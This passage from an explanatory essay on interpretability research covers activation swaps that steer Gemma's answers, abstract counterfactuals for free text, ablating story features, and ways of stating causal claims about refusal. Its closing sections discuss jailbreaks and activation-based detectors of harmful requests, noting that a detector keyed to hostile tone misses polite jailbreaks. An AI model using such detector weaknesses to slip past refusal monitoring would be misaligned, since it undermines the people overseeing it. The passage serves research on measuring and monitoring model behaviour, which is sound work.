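| The correct answer | 92.4% | 72.1% |
| No swap | 25.6% | 30.6% |

When Gemma is wrong, the correct answer poorly describes what its activations contain, so training toward it gives worse directions. Most of the improvement came from keeping Gemma's degree of confidence. How the remaining probability was divided among the other options made little difference.

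This doesn't establish that the directions hold the position of the chosen option, because a swap that moved the answer letter itself would also pass if the questions all label their options A to D. A separate experiment on simpler questions gives better evidence. Muratore and Mathis trained the directions on options with capital letters and then changed the labels. Every swap worked when both questions used lowercase letters, and 92% to 96% worked when the source used digits and the base used capitals. But only 45% to 49% worked when the base used digits, although Gemma answers 95% of such questions correctly. The directions apparently hold the position in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but Gemma also uses something else when the options are numbered. Directions found with DAS behaved the same way.

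### Requesting an answer without a source

Because the answers are listed, a researcher can also request one directly. Muratore and Mathis trained a second component that takes the requested answer and computes how far to move the activations along the learned directions. They limited the change to roughly the largest that ordinary swaps produce.

On held-out multiple-choice prompts, Gemma gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time, the same rate as in the science test. The same component reached 81.7% with directions from DAS and 34.2% with random directions. It can also be used to target readings that no prompt produces, such as an even split between two options.

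For the carry, only 63.7% of requests succeeded, compared with 50% by chance. Of the two listed sums, the requested one ranked higher 93.2% of the time, so Gemma often moved toward the requested sum but output a number that was neither. Adding the declared mass to the loss raised the success rate to 75.0% but lowered the share of cases where the requested sum ranked higher to 77.3%.

These results are about control, so, as with the supposed carry in Llama, they don't show that the network normally uses these directions.

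### What the list leaves out

A semantic program does not specify the algorithm. The same program would fit a network that checks the four options one at a time and a network that compares them all at once. Muratore and Mathis also concede that several different sets of directions may pass the test, and that a set may change the answer by a route unrelated to the variable. The false-target test used for Llama's carry would work here too, for example with the option *after* the source's option as the target.

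The method also still requires a researcher to list the answers. For the carry in 47 + 28, these are 75 and 65. To write them, the researcher has to solve the sum and know how a carry changes it, so the program saves little work. For refusal, a researcher might list opening words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", but many replies start in other ways, so the declared mass could be low. The opening also doesn't always show whether the model complies. No such list is possible for a story.

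### Grouping texts by meaning

The alternative is to let the network write freely and then sort the texts into groups. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) does this to answer questions about what a model would have written in a different situation.

Earlier methods handled such questions one token at a time. Random sampling can be described as adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. The methods inferred which random numbers could have led to the observed token and reused them in the new situation. Reusing them always makes that token more likely.

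Pona and colleagues use a text adventure to show how a token-level method can go wrong. The player meets a bear and can choose 1 to face it, 2 to hide or 3 to run away. The model chooses 2. In another scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 means facing it while 1 and 3 are cautious. Based on the model's earlier choice of 2, a token-level method predicts that it would be more likely to face the lion.

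The method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, here whether it is cautious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Options 1 and 3 are cautious, and option 2 is facing the lion. After observing a cautious choice with the bear, the method might raise the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.9. Options 1 and 3 keep their original ratio, so they rise to 0.54 and 0.36, and option 2 drops to 0.10. For free text, the method samples many texts, classifies each one and reweights them in the same way.

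This suggests how to score an interchange intervention on the lighthouse story. If the output variable is the keeper's fate, any story in which the keeper drowns would match a prediction of drowning. The researcher still has to propose a variable and say what swapping it should do, but doesn't have to predict the story's wording.

Pona and colleagues didn't run such swaps. In one experiment, they altered GPT-2 XL's activations so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether each person kept the same profession. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and 4% with theirs. In another, they replaced the last word of a prompt and checked whether the text's emotion changed. It did in 32% of cases with the token-level method and 2% with theirs.

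These differences partly follow from the design, because the classifier that the method uses to favour texts with the original profession also measures whether the profession stayed the same. As a more independent check, Pona and colleagues measured how similar the generated texts were to one another. Their method produced the more similar set in 72% to 82% of cases, but this measure doesn't test whether the texts kept the original meaning.

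### Errors in the grouping

The profession classifier had an F1 score of 0.85, and the emotion classifier only 0.63. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, and 1 is perfect.) In one published example, after an intervention on a journalist's biography, the token-level text describes a woman with a law degree who is managing editor of a weekly column. The classifier labelled her an attorney, so this counts as a change of profession, but many readers would say she is still a journalist.

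We can work out how random errors affect an IIA. Suppose a classifier sorts stories into two kinds of ending and is right 85% of the time, whatever the swap did. A swap that always works then scores 85%, and one that never works scores 15%. A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for it:

*true IIA = (measured IIA − 0.15) / 0.70*

A measured 71% would mean that 80% of the swaps worked.

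The correction fails if the errors depend on the swap. If the classifier tends to label a story sad whenever it rains, a swap that changed only the weather would look as if it had changed the ending. To check for this, people would have to label a sample of the texts written after swaps, because a classifier that works on ordinary stories may not work on those.

Pona and colleagues also tried a version without fixed categories, in which another language model reads the sampled texts, proposes groups and assigns each text to one. This avoids choosing the categories by hand, but the groups can differ from one case to the next. The results were also weaker for emotions. With GPT-2 XL, the group changed in 27% of cases, compared with 2% with the fixed categories.

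The researcher still has to judge how many groups of endings to use. With only two groups, a story in which the keeper drowns and one in which the keeper's dog dies might both count as "sad", while with 200, few stories would match any prediction.

### Average effects over many texts

A researcher who can't say what any single text should contain may still be able to predict how a large number of texts will change on average. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make such a claim about story writing in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*.

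They measured how story-like a text is with three ratings from 1 to 5. Agency is how clearly the text follows particular characters, event sequencing is how clearly one thing happens after another, and world building is how well a reader can imagine the setting. They looked for sparse autoencoder features that were more active in story-like text, using 13,530 passages rated by other language models. They found 2,529 such features in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B, less than 1% of the total in each case.

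They then removed these features while the models responded to 900 prompts, which formed 450 pairs such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". For comparison, they removed ten random sets of features of the same size. Two language models rated the results. The table shows the average change in each rating.

| | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
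| Gemma, selected features | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma, random features | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |
| Llama, selected features | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
| Llama, random features | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |

The 95% margins are at most 0.11 for the selected features and 0.16 for the random ones, so chance can't explain the gap. In one example, Llama was asked for a story about repairing a bicycle and wrote about a rider who swerves, hits a pothole and falls off. Without the features most closely associated with agency, it wrote general advice on bicycle repair.

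The random sets are a useful control, but they match the selected ones only in number. Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, so removing a random set may disturb the network much less. Removing the selected sets did cause more damage, with 13% to 14% of the texts repetitive or nearly empty, compared with about 7% for random sets. Liu and colleagues excluded these texts and still found a larger drop than with any of the ten random sets.

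Results on other tasks also suggest that the damage wasn't general. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 11.6 percentage points in Gemma and 7.1 in Llama. On science questions, accuracy fell by only half a point in both models. Removing a random set of equally active features would be a stricter control.

The ratings seem fairly reliable. The two judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on each of the three scales. But the humans rated ordinary passages, not text from a damaged model.

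If the three ratings corresponded to three separate variables in the network, removing the features for one should mainly lower that rating. Liu and colleagues tested this by assigning each feature to the rating it followed most closely. These are the results for Llama's stories:

| Features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.57 |
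| Event sequencing | −0.99 | −1.59 | −0.91 |
| World building | −0.45 | −0.64 | −0.44 |

Removing the agency features lowered the event rating more than removing the event features did, and the world-building features had no special effect on world building. So the three ratings are a poor guide to how Llama's story writing divides into parts. Some of the features may not be about stories, since automatic descriptions of several of them mention only punctuation.

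The study therefore supports a claim such as "On these 900 prompts, removing these 1,211 features lowers Llama's average agency rating by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.1 for random sets of the same size." Liu and colleagues limit their causal claims to the sets as a whole because they didn't test features one at a time. Their title includes the word "mechanisms", which readers may take as a stronger claim.

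As with IIA, an average can hide differences between individual cases. A drop of 1.5 points could mean that every story became somewhat less focused on its characters, or that half of them lost 3 points and the rest didn't change. Researchers can report the spread along with the average without taking more measurements.

Similarly, a researcher could report how much an intervention changes a network's refusal rate without having a theory of which requests the network refuses.

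### Three kinds of claim about refusal

The least committed option is to make no proposal about what happens inside the network and to state exactly what was measured. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out a vocabulary for this in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They ask researchers to specify three things:

- the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question;
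- the class of interventions, meaning which changes to the network count;
- the equivalence class, meaning the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

They also sort claims into the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, using refusal as their example. In the table, a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Kind of claim | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
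|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Interventional | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | When a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal in that run. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

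Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. A probe might predict refusals from layer 15 only because an earlier layer affects both layer 15 and the reply. An intervention at layer 15 could rule this out. But if adding a direction there makes the model refuse more often, the researcher has found a way to control refusal without showing that the network has a refusal variable at that layer. Joshi and colleagues suggest further tests for such a variable, such as whether the direction works on other kinds of prompt and combines as expected with other interventions.

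They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without special data, which seems too pessimistic for a single run of a network. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but a researcher can run the same prompt again with different activations. If the network always picks the most likely token, the second run shows what would have happened. With random sampling, the researcher has to say what stays fixed between the runs. Fixing the random numbers for each token can give a different answer from fixing only the meaning of the reply, as in the example of the bear and the lion.

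Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. They call this a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. They attribute the result to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

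### Saying which explanations remain

The experiments a researcher has tried determine which explanations remain possible. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if every harmful request in a test is also rude, no experiment on those requests can separate a direction for harm from one for rudeness.

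A claim about refusal that followed their advice might look like this:

| | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The change in the share of outright refusals, over 500 harmless requests with eight replies each |
| Interventions | Swaps along one direction at layer 15, on the last token before the reply, with sources from a fixed list of harmful requests |
| Explanations left | The direction holds harmfulness, the finished decision to refuse, or something that goes with harm in this list, such as a hostile tone |

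Writing down the last row also helps choose the next experiment. A harmful request that the network answers, such as the chemist's question about a dangerous reaction, separates harmfulness from the decision to refuse. If swapping from that request still causes refusals, the direction can't encode only the decision to refuse. Politely worded harmful requests would test the third explanation.

This claim is much less informative than a high-level model that passes its tests. It leaves out how the network recognises harm and what the reply will contain. But researchers can make the claim without inventing a rule for harm, and others can check it.

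### Whether useful proxies are enough

Some researchers doubt that such care is needed. Joshi and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues for a pragmatic approach to interpretability. Researchers start with a practical goal, choose a proxy task on which success would mean progress toward that goal, and judge a method by its performance on the proxy, not by whether it has found the network's true variables. For refusal, the goal might be to catch dangerous requests, and the proxy might be to detect a collection of known jailbreaks. If a detector built on the network's activations catches these jailbreaks, it may not matter whether the detector responds to harm or to something that accompanies harm.

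The approach has a clear advantage for behaviours like these because it avoids the question of what "harmful" stands for. It also guards against relying on measures that look good without being useful, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy matters only if it carries over to the real task. If the detector responds to a hostile tone, it will do well on a collection of hostile jailbreaks but miss polite ones. Expecting it to work elsewhere requires ruling out explanations that would fit its success on the proxy but make it fail in use, and the pragmatic approach was meant to avoid that work. They cite cases where probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed.

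The reply is convincing for jailbreaks, because the people who write them look for the cases that the proxy left out. It is less convincing when the inputs in use closely resemble the tested ones. Someone who wants a model to write fewer stories in technical manuals can try an intervention on a few hundred manuals and use it if it works. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing under varied conditions partly solves the problem, and they haven't yet shown that their own framework can predict failures.
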